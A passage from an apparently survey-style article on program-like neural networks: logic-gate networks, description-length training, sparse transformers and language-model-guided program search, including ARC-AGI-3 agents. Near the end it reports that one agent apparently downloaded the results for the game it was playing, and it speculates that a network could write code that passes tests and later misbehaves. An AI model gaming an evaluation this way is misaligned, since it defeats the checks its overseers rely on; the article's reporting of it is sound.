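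Zhang and colleagues' design does better than MIPS because it also solves five further tasks with decimals, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. They compare their design with MIPS rather than with an ordinary transformer, so it isn't clear how much the restrictions reduce accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues can also steer which program the network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computes `prev + max(0, x - prev)`. When they removed the arithmetic modules, the network instead learned a head that copies the larger number directly.

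Training can fail even when the network could represent a solution. A network with two layers of two-input modules can compute the parity of three bits by taking the XOR of two bits in the first layer and combining the result with the third bit in the second. Training this network failed, but it succeeded when the modules read three inputs. The likely reason, as with hidden parities, is that half of the solution doesn't improve performance by itself.

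### Networks of logic gates

Another line of work trains actual logic circuits. In the networks that Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, every node is a logic gate with two inputs. A gate outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of two bits, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR. Training chooses one of them for each node.

To allow small steps, the inputs may be any numbers between 0 and 1, and each gate becomes a formula. AND is a · b, OR is a + b − a · b, and XOR is a + b − 2 · a · b. As *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) sets out, a node outputs the mixture

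o = Σ pᵢ · fᵢ(a, b)

where fᵢ is one of the 16 formulas and pᵢ its share, calculated from 16 adjustable weights by the same softmax as above. Suppose a node has shares of 0.6 for XOR, 0.3 for OR and 0.1 for AND. If both inputs are 1, the outputs of the three gates are 0, 1 and 1, so the mixture is 0.4. After training, the node keeps only the gate with the largest share, XOR, and outputs 0. Gates further on that had adapted to 0.4 now receive something else, as in Transformer Programs.

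Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace the training problems of these networks to the 16 weights each node uses to mix the possible gates. In the extreme case where all 16 gates have equal shares, the mixture outputs one half whatever the inputs are, so the slope is zero and earlier layers learn nothing. Their version uses only four weights per node, one for each combination of the two input bits. It converged in 8.5 times fewer training steps, with about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

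These networks are attractive mainly because they are fast. Petersen and colleagues reported in 2022 that one processor core could classify more than a million handwritten digits per second. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) lists a network for classifying brain-wave recordings that has 49,024 weights during training and compiles to 3,064 gates, one for every 16 weights. An ordinary network of similar size must use all its weights for every recording.

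Accuracy falls on harder pictures. In 2024, a version by Petersen and colleagues with 61 million gates correctly classified 86.3 per cent of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Good ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent on the same collection.

The result is a circuit with a fixed number of inputs and no loops. In *LILogic Net* (2025), training also determines the wiring, which the original design fixed in advance, but the result is still a circuit. These circuits generally don't reuse gates, but according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), researchers have built convolutional versions, which apply the same gates to every part of a picture, and recurrent ones, which can apply the same gates at every step. With or without reuse, the wires have no names, and a circuit of 61 million gates is too large for anyone to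 follow.

### What the restrictions secure

| Design | Uniform | Compact through reuse | Discrete named variables | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | no | rarely | yes, except for the final weights | piece by piece |
| Discrete Transformer | for some tasks | often | named, but with decimals | yes, after simplification |
| Logic-gate networks | only if recurrent | only if convolutional or recurrent | discrete, unnamed | no |

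The restrictions mostly give the network discrete or named variables. They do much less to make it compact and uniform, and the objection to neural networks depends on those two properties rather than on the variables. Training error measures whether answers are correct on inputs of the training lengths, so a 713-line program for reversal scores about as well as a three-line one.

The operations the designer provides largely determine how uniform the code is. Transformer Programs compare positions by number, so "one position back" takes a separate case for each position. In the Discrete Transformer, heads can use relative distances, so the same rule takes one line and works for inputs of any length.

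Relative distances don't help with a running sum. The Discrete Transformer's input for that task is a list of ten numbers followed by the sums so far. To get the next sum, the extracted program adds the latest sum to the number nine places back, which is the next number in the list. With eleven numbers, it would have to look ten places back, so the program works only for lists of ten. A loop that adds each number to a total works for any length, and MIPS can extract such loops because a recurrent network already runs as a loop.

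## Can training be made to prefer short or sparse models?

Ordinary training error doesn't reward short programs. One remedy is to keep a general network and add the model's length to what training minimises, which requires a way to measure a network's length. Most training already includes a penalty on the weights, but that penalty doesn't measure length.

### Why small weights are not short descriptions

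The two usual penalties are L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2, or weight decay, which adds up their squares. Neither counts the bits needed to write the weights down, as Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) do in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. They write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. An integer with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits: d ones and a zero to mark its length, then the digits themselves. The weight 2/5, for example, takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

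The table applies this code to three small networks with three weights each.

| Weights | L1 (absolute values) | L2 (squares) | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 8/7, 11/7, 16/7 | 5 | 9 | 53 |
| 268/219, 319/219, 508/219 | 5 | 9 | 111 |

Both penalties are the same for all three networks, and larger denominators can make the description arbitrarily long without changing either penalty.

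Penalties on weight size can favour a longer description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 1/10 (0.1) and 1117/50,000 (0.02234). The second is smaller, so its penalty is lower, but it takes 57 bits to encode, while the first takes 13. In the extreme case, a network could store its whole training text in the digits of one small weight, and the penalty on that weight would still be low.

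The L2 penalty measures length in a language where all weights have the same precision and small ones have short codes. It sometimes favors simpler solutions, as when weight decay moved the modular addition network from a table to a rule. But in this language 1117/50,000 has a shorter code than 1/10 because it is smaller, so this measure of length is a poor match for what people mean by a short program.

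### Recurrent networks that minimise their own length

Lan, Geyer and colleagues train recurrent networks by minimum description length, minimising the bits needed to encode the network plus the bits needed to encode the data using that network. The network's encoding covers the number of units, the connections, the weights and the function that each unit applies. A function that passes on the weighted sum of the unit's inputs unchanged adds no bits, one that replaces negative values with zero adds 4, and one that outputs only 0 or 1 adds 8.

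Gradient descent can't minimise this cost, because the number of bits jumps when a weight changes slightly. The weight 1/2 takes 9 bits, and 501/1000 takes 41. The researchers therefore use a genetic algorithm, which repeats three steps:

1. Pick two networks at random from a population and compare their total cost.
2. Copy the better one with a random change, such as a new connection, one unit fewer or a different numerator.
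3. Replace the worse one with this copy.

They ran this on 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, so each run tried about three billion networks.

The simplest task is to predict the next symbol in strings made up of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The training set had 500 strings, none with more than 22 a's. The winning network has one hidden unit, which adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. The output for "end of string" is always about 3 × 10^(−7). When the counter returns to zero, the outputs for a and b are zero or negative. The network treats negative outputs as zero and divides each output by the total, so "end of string" gets a probability of 1.

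The network is small enough for Lan and colleagues to write down the value of every unit at every stage and prove that its probabilities are right to within 10^(−6) for strings of any length. They give similar proofs for five other tasks. One is binary addition, for which the search found a network using the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. That network applies the same carrying rule as the loop that MIPS extracted. The best of 84 kinds of ordinary recurrent network got 79.4 per cent of the digits right on larger numbers. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the objectives, since the network that MIPS translated had learned exact addition by ordinary training. But Michaud and colleagues also favoured short models, in a cruder way, by looking for the smallest network that worked.

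A better test of the objective is to keep the genetic search and change only what it minimises. The results are for strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, where the lowest possible loss is 0.258 bits per symbol.

| What the search minimises | Hidden units | Connections | Loss on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training data | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| The same plus L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
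| The same plus L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| The same plus the network's length | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

An infinite loss means that the network gave a probability of zero to a symbol that occurred.

The search failed on strings with two kinds of nested brackets, which require a stack. A suitable network that Lan and colleagues built by hand totalled 147,804 bits, while the best network the search found totalled 148,497. The right solution therefore scored better on the objective, but the search didn't find it. Lan and colleagues suspect that a stack is useful only once it is complete, so the steps towards it bring no gain. Gradient descent fails to learn hidden parities for the same reason.

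Two later papers examine whether ordinary training would at least keep a perfect solution it was given. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of an LSTM, a common recurrent design, by hand so that it counts a's and b's correctly. This network is at a minimum of the two-part cost but not of the training loss, with or without L1 or L2. The best LSTM that gradient descent found was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and validated on strings with at most 71, and it made its first mistake at 73.

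Abudy and colleagues started from perfect networks for six small languages. With L1, L2 or no penalty, training moved away from these networks and the loss on new strings rose. Under gradient descent, the loss was in most cases at most 5 per cent above the optimum. They tried only one strength of each penalty. With the two-part objective, the genetic search usually kept the perfect network or found a shorter one that performed about as well.

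There were exceptions, which Abudy and colleagues play down. For two kinds of brackets, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. This added 9 bits to the loss on the training data, so the total of network size and loss fell by more than 240 bits, but the loss on new strings ended up 2 per cent above the optimum. The Fermat test similarly has a shorter total length than trial division when there are few exceptions to encode. Even with a correct measure of length, a learner can choose a rule that is too short to be accurate.

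None of these networks has more than a few dozen units. In the experiments of Abudy and colleagues, each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, and nobody has yet tried the method on a transformer. Still, the genetic algorithm needed only a few billion attempts to find the counting network, which takes 139 bits to encode, whereas a list of all networks up to that length could have as many as 10^41 entries.

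### What the shortest network would guarantee

Chatterjee and Sudijono prove their bound on the errors of the shortest fitting network by counting. If no description is the beginning of another, at most 2^k networks have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A network with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. If the true rule has a description of k bits, the shortest fitting network can't be longer than that, so a network with an error rate above ε can be chosen only if at least one such network among those 2^k fits all the examples by chance. The number of examples needed to make this unlikely is roughly proportional to k, as in the formula that Pinon and his co-authors use. For a rule of 300 bits, about 21,000 examples are enough to get below 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. The argument isn't specific to networks, and *Recursive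 Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states it for any description language.

In the primality example of Chatterjee and Sudijono, the bound of order (ln N)/m leaves out a large factor. Their program for primes, as they write it, has seven statements and seven variables, and if N is 10^20, its products reach 10^40. If the unknown constant in their bound is 1, the error rate is at most about 1.5 million divided by m. A billion examples, only one in 100 billion of the numbers in the range, would reduce that bound to 0.15 per cent. Always answering "not prime" is wrong about 2.2 per cent of the time. The true constant is probably larger than 1, because their language has to build multiplication from additions.

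The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the shortest network, and Chatterjee and Sudijono don't train one. The theorem also gives no guarantee for numbers beyond the limit N. If some of the labels are wrong and the network must fit every label, it does worse than the best possible predictor but still better than guessing.

### A description-length objective for transformers

Every code for weights misses some regularities. For example, the fractions that Lan and colleagues use to encode weights get no shorter when a block of weights repeats. The universal codes that Shaw and colleagues describe capture every regularity, to within a constant length, but a transformer has limited time and memory and can only approach them. A family of codes for transformers is asymptotically optimal if, for every such limit and every data set, its shortest total length is at most a constant longer than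 the two-part code length of the best program within the limit. The constant must not depend on the data or the limit. As the limit rises, the bound falls to that of the universal codes.

Such codes exist because a transformer can act as an interpreter. Shaw and colleagues use ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, to build a transformer that simulates a universal Turing machine. The attention and feedforward weights are the same for every program. The program, a string z of |z| bits, is stored in the embeddings of extra tokens placed before the input. If the code gives each such setting of the weights a length of |z| bits plus a constant, every program's description is about as long for the transformer as for the Turing machine. More running time requires more layers, and more memory requires more extra tokens.

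The constant includes the bits needed to describe the interpreter, and simulating a Turing machine step by step leaves most of a transformer's capacity for parallel computation unused. Shaw and colleagues therefore treat the simulation as a worst case, since a flexible code may give some models much shorter descriptions.

Shaw and colleagues then construct a version that gradient descent can train. It describes each weight by a range of likely values instead of one exact number. If the ranges were intervals, for example, narrowing a weight from a width of 2 to a width of 0.25 would take 3 bits, while a weight that makes no difference could keep its full range and take none. The method uses mixtures of bell curves instead of intervals. Many weights share one mixture as their prior, so they take fewer bits to describe when they gather around a few common values. All layers also share the same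 weights, so the description does not grow with the running time. They prove that this objective is also asymptotically optimal.

They tested it on parity, starting some runs from random weights, as usual, and others from a solution they had written by hand and compiled with ALTA.

| Starting weights | What training minimises | Length of the model, bits | Loss on the training data, bits | Right on longer strings |
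|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary error | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks were right on every training string. The objective ranks the general solution first, by a factor of about 3,000, but gradient descent from random weights finds a solution far from it that does little better than guessing on longer strings. A plain two-layer network that only had to copy its input failed in a similar way. In that network, the shared mixture collapsed into a single bell curve, so the weights no longer had several values to gather around. Shaw and colleagues suggest this collapse as one possible cause and leave better optimisers to future work.

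The method has therefore not gone beyond parity. More encouragingly, the same paper finds that three ordinary techniques together give a code within about log R_s bits of the program's length, where R_s is the memory limit. These are rounding the weights to a few values, sharing them across layers, and choosing the number of extra tokens to fit the task. The extra tokens can even come from a fixed vocabulary, in which case searching for a short program becomes searching for a short prompt.

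One can also measure a network's length without encoding its weights. A learner predicts each example before training on it, and its total loss is called the prequential code length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the prequential code length minus the finished network's total loss on the same data is an upper bound on a description length of the final weights. However, this description length is relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce, so a network can be short by this measure without being short as a program.

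### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Sparsity is easier to train for than length. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could return if later steps made it large enough.

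To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that still did it well, by freezing units or channels at their average values and checking whether the rest sufficed. Interpretability researchers call such a part a circuit, and its size here is the number of non-zero weights connecting its units and channels. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well overall.

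The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head looks for the position where the first unit responded and copies the value of the other unit from there.
3. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single mark.

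Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted uses its opening marker to avoid it. A sparse circuit can therefore be easy to follow without computing a rule that works for inputs of every length.

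With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. A sparse model isn't necessarily short, however. Sparsity shortens the description of a single behaviour rather than that of the whole model, which has to include which weights are non-zero. If a million out of a billion are, their positions add about 11 bits each, which the description of an ordinary network with a million weights doesn't include.

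The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They also could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing the small circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists both problems as open.

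To use the method with less compute, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with linear maps that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar intervention for colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. A comment from within the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train new models as a disadvantage that the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

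### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A circuit that can do a task when the rest of the model is frozen may not be what the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. He then used the pruning method to look for a circuit for an absurd task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. He found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 units.

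He also used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by looking up the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it can't rely only on the second name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed on nearly all of those sentences.

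Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which he thinks might have given more faithful but larger circuits. His results cast more doubt on the factor of 16, which depends on pruning, than on the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes made by the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters. To test a function on new text, they restore the weight only where the function returns true. The function passes only if it returns true at no more than half of the positions, restoring the weight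 there undoes at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25 per cent.

About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in a sparse model by Gao and colleagues had a short description that passed the test, as did about 10 per cent in a sparse model by Drori. In two ordinary models, the shares were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training therefore seems to change the weights themselves, not just the output of the pruning method. But most non-zero weights in the sparse models still failed, and a passing description specifies when a weight matters without explaining what it computes.

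## Can a search write the code directly?

The methods so far start with a network and try to extract something like a program from its weights. Another approach is to learn the source code itself, using a network only to suggest what to write. The final predictor is then written in Python or another programming language.

Most systems of this kind repeat a loop:

1. A network receives a description of the task or some examples, and often the best programs found so far. It writes a new program.
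2. A computer runs the program on the data, with a time limit in case it never finishes.
3. A scoring function compares the outputs with the right answers, or measures the quality of whatever the program built.
4. The search keeps the program if it scores well. It then asks the network to revise it or to write a fresh one.

Unlike gradient descent, this loop needs only the score, so it still works when a small edit changes everything a program does. But the network has to suggest good programs often enough. A blind search, such as Levin search, has to consider about 10^30 candidates to find a 100-bit program. If a network writes a good program one time in five, 17 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one.

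### Small languages before language models

*DeepCoder* (2017) describes an early version that solved tasks like the most basic ones on programming-contest websites. From a few inputs and outputs, a network estimated which functions the program probably contained, such as sorting a list or dropping its negative entries. An ordinary search then tried those functions first. For example, 34 functions can form 45 million chains of five. If the network narrows the choice to ten functions, 100,000 chains remain. If the program is a chain of ten functions instead of five, the same narrowing still leaves 10 billion chains.

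Researchers therefore had to pick a small language before the search began. In *DeepCoder, Learning to write programs*, Fijalkow (2019) calls this the first design choice. A small language keeps the search short but leaves out most programs. AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020) instead built learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations by random mutation and selection, and rediscovered small networks trained by gradient descent. But most random mutations are useless, so it needed a great deal of computation to find short programs.

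A third line of work lets programs call trained networks for the parts that are hard to write down. Chaudhuri (2025) surveys this work in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*. *Houdini* (2018) describes one such system and notes that TerpreT needed a detailed hand-written template for even the simplest tasks.

Language models trained on public code eased this trade-off. They write in a general-purpose language such as Python, but mostly generate programs that a person could plausibly have written.

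### Program search and gradient descent on the same tasks

Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, directly compared the two ways of learning. Each task had 200 labelled examples, usually strings of 100 bits or digits. A language model saw 100 of them and wrote up to five Python functions. The computer then chose the function with the fewest errors on the other 100, without telling the model how its attempts had scored. The final test used 10,000 new strings.

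The table shows the percentage of correct answers reported in a 2026 revision of the paper. Guessing would get 50 percent. The first two columns show the best of three networks with one to two billion weights. The last two both use GPT-5, which could run code while it worked. The direct answers cover only 100 test strings.

| Task | Trained from random weights | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | GPT-5 answers directly | GPT-5 writes a program |
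|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51 | 51 | 79 | 100 |
| Nested brackets of two kinds | 52 | 53 | 59 | 100 |
| Parity after mixing neighbouring bits | 50 | 51 | 46 | 100 |
| Is the number prime? | 59 | 59 | 62 | 100 |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56 | 60 | 56 | 81 |
| Parity of the string's SHA-256 hash | 51 | 51 | 46 | 50 |

Gradient descent still failed with more data. A smaller network trained on 100,000 examples of the hidden parity fitted them almost perfectly, but was right on only 50.7 per cent of new strings. A learner that picked the shortest program that fitted that many examples would be at least 99.5 per cent accurate on new strings, according to the same kind of bound that Pinon and his co-authors use.

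With 200 examples, that bound guarantees nothing. The confidence comes from the held-out examples instead. A program that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 held-out examples, so the chance that at least one of five such programs passes is at most 3 per cent.

GPT-5 found the hidden bits only when it could run code. Without code, it scored 50.4 per cent on the hidden parity and 52.9 per cent on primes. In a recorded run, the model first tried simple rules and then used row reduction modulo 2, which gradient descent fails to discover. It found which 10 of the 100 bits mattered by applying an algorithm it recalled, rather than by guessing.

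The model may have learned the answers in training. The prompt contains only the examples and a request for a short function that explains them, without naming the task. The hidden bits were drawn at random, so no training text could have contained them. But parity, nested brackets and primality tests are textbook material, so the model may have had an advantage over the networks in the first column, which weren't trained on textbooks.

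Adding 47 before testing for primality makes the rule less familiar but only a few characters longer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 81 per cent, and ranged from 78 to 87 per cent across five other wordings of the prompt. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't merely recall known patterns. That is fair, since every other method did worse. However, the correct program would have scored 100 per cent, so making the rule less familiar did reduce the method's accuracy.

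The search failed on the hash task even though SHA-256 is well known and the correct program is about one line long with Python's standard library. It failed because the examples, like the output of a good pseudorandom generator, contain no clue that any known efficient method can use.

The advantage disappeared on five ordinary data sets, including one on incomes and one on mushrooms. The researchers randomly rescaled and shifted the inputs so that the model wouldn't recognise them. The programs came within two percentage points of the best standard method on all five and beat it on one. This fits Zaremba's distinction between rules and dictionaries. Program search does much better than standard methods when a short rule explains everything, but it has little advantage when the data consist of many weak tendencies.

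### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

When the goal is a good construction rather than a rule that explains some data, the search can keep improving its programs for thousands of rounds. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024.

One of their problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, chosen so that no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. With two coordinates, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). With eight coordinates, there are 6,561 points to choose from, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496.

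The researchers wrote a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that causes no conflict. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The best function it found multiplies a point's score by constants such as 1.5 or 0.5, depending on where the zeros are and which coordinates match. With this function, the program builds a cap set of 512 points.

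AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, can change whole files of code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system draws earlier programs from a database, has language models modify them, and returns only the best correct results. The database keeps a variety of programs, for example by separating them into several populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other idea.

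*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling among its applications. The program AlphaEvolve found there decides which of Google's machines should run a new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest value of

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

gets the job. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and its score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 64 GB free, so m is 0.125 and its score is −4.9. The job goes to A. On B it would use up half the processors while leaving most of the memory idle. Google DeepMind reported that the formula recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average.

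*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user usually supplies the evaluator. Writing a good one can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve now has many successors. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *CVEvolve* (2026) applies the idea to processing scientific data.

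In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks to study where the gains come from. The most common kind of edit only changed numerical constants. Edits that changed the algorithm's structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

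They also took 15 programs from partway through runs on mathematical tasks and tuned only their constants, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 cases the result was at least as good as the best program from the full run. Much of the later search had therefore done what a standard method for tuning constants could have done with few evaluations.

These searches favour short programs only if the scoring function rewards them. On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the run's starting program and contained 70 per cent more numerical constants. Programs can also fit the scoring function too closely. On one programming-contest problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

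### World models written as code

A world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a certain action. It is usually a network, but it can also be a program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. For a player who moves along a corridor, it could be

```
def step(x, action, walls):
    new = x + 1 if action == "right" else x - 1
    return x if new in walls else new
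```

The system tests such a program by replaying what it has already seen. If the player once walked through a wall after picking up a key, `step` gives the wrong position for that move, and the system sends the mismatch to the language model so it can fix the program. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang and colleagues published in 2024, learns this way. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), it also imposes an optimism constraint. Roughly, the program must allow some way to reach a reward, which gives the agent a reason to explore.

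*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a finished world model of this kind makes no calls to a language model, so an agent can try out thousands of plans with little computation. Building the model can still take a lot of computation, because the language model has to rewrite the program repeatedly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that the program gives the same result every time and can be formally verified.

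Exactness matters most over many steps. If a network predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and every error persists, only 36 per cent of its 20-step predictions are right. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested programs and models in worlds whose rules can be written down. Checked programs stayed exact over 20 steps, while the errors of a small trained network and of a language model predicting step by step built up until their forecasts were useless.

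The same paper leaves worlds that consist of raw images to learned models. No one has a short program that turns the pixels of a street scene into a list of cars and pedestrians, and `step` needs such a list as input. *Code World Model* (2026) uses code to keep track of the state of the world and a trained video model to turn that state into pictures.

### Chollet's case and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet has argued for years that program search should do what networks can't. According to the outline in Palermo's *Talk Review* (2021), his 2020 NeurIPS talk started with the limits of deep learning in abstraction, moved to discrete program search as the way to learn to reason, and then combined the two. Turing Post reports his complaints that deep learning needs huge data sets, is brittle, and struggles with reasoning.

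Like the systems above, his proposed combination uses a network to guide the search for a program. The Decoder reports in *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans* that he left Google and founded a company, Ndea, to pursue it. In April 2026, Ndea quoted him as saying he wanted to build an alternative to deep learning called "Symbolic Descent".

Chollet also created the ARC benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience. The third, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At its release, leading models scored below 1 per cent.

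Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested something close to Chollet's idea. His agent is a language model that writes a Python world model of each game:

1. It plays, records what happens and writes a program that should reproduce every frame so far.
2. A checking tool replays the recorded moves and reports any differences.
3. The agent simplifies the program, replacing special cases with general rules, and checks it again. This is an informal substitute for minimum description length.
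4. It searches for a winning plan inside the program, and then carries the plan out in the real game. If a real frame differs from the predicted one, the plan stops and the program needs repair.

Only moves in the real game count towards the score, so the agent can plan and test freely inside its own program. The table compares his results with those of a general language model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published the language model's results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

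| System | Explicit program | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's agent with GPT-5.4 | required | his own, run locally | 25 public | 41.3% |
| The same agent with GPT-5.5 | required | his own, run locally | 25 public | 58.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning in text | not scored | ARC Prize's Standard harness | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning in text | not scored | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, with context management designed by OpenAI | semi-private | 99.9% |

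These systems aren't directly comparable, because the models, the games and the harnesses all differ. Rodionov reported his own scores and had no access to the private games. He also hasn't yet measured how well the same models do without the world model. In preliminary tests, simpler versions of the agent seemed to do about as well, but he discarded those tests because the setup had security flaws.

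The agent's scores also varied a lot between games and runs. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 games but scored 0 on one where it had scored 37 with the weaker GPT-5.4. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program early and keeps refining it instead of considering another.

The results support a modest version of Chollet's argument, that an explicit, tested program is a workable way to handle unfamiliar rules. They count against the stronger claim that language models can't handle them without a separate program search, since Astra did well without one. Astra may still have written some code, because ARC Prize scores only the moves.

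Chollet could answer that reasoning in text is already a form of program search. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC benchmark in December 2024, he described its reasoning as a search over programs written in natural language. The description has some merit, since a chain of thought, like a program, runs step by step with a memory. But if any successful reasoning in text counts as program search, the argument is no longer a reason to prefer code.

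### What one can check when the network stays opaque

The main objection to this approach is that it only moves the problem. People can inspect the code, but nobody can read the network that proposes it, which is a large language model trained by gradient descent.

Singhal and colleagues answer that the model "need not be trusted as a predictor", because held-out examples decide which program to keep. The strength of this answer depends on how much the check covers. The check is complete for the cap set of 512 points. Any two points determine the third point that would conflict with them, so a computer can confirm the result by checking all 130,816 pairs, regardless of where the program came from.

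When a rule is learned from examples, testing can only partly check it. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes 100 held-out examples 99 per cent of the time. When several programs pass, which one is chosen depends on what the network tends to write. That tendency is a prior nobody chose, which is what Christiano objects to in ordinary networks. A network with its own aims could, in principle, favour a program that passes every test and misbehaves later.

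The finished code may also reveal little about how the network arrived at it. In an earlier version of Rodionov's setup, the agent could recover the hidden name of the game and had access to the internet. In one run, it appears to have downloaded a record of results for the game it was playing. Rodionov found this by auditing the run's logs. He has since closed these routes and doesn't use results from the earlier version.

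This approach lets users switch off the opaque part of the system once the search is over. The remaining program doesn't change unless somebody edits it. Users can run it on millions of inputs, correct a single line, or try to prove it correct, as Michaud and colleagues did with the addition program they extracted from a network. It also runs quickly. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, a selected program took 0.2 seconds per test string, while GPT-5 took 54 seconds to answer directly.

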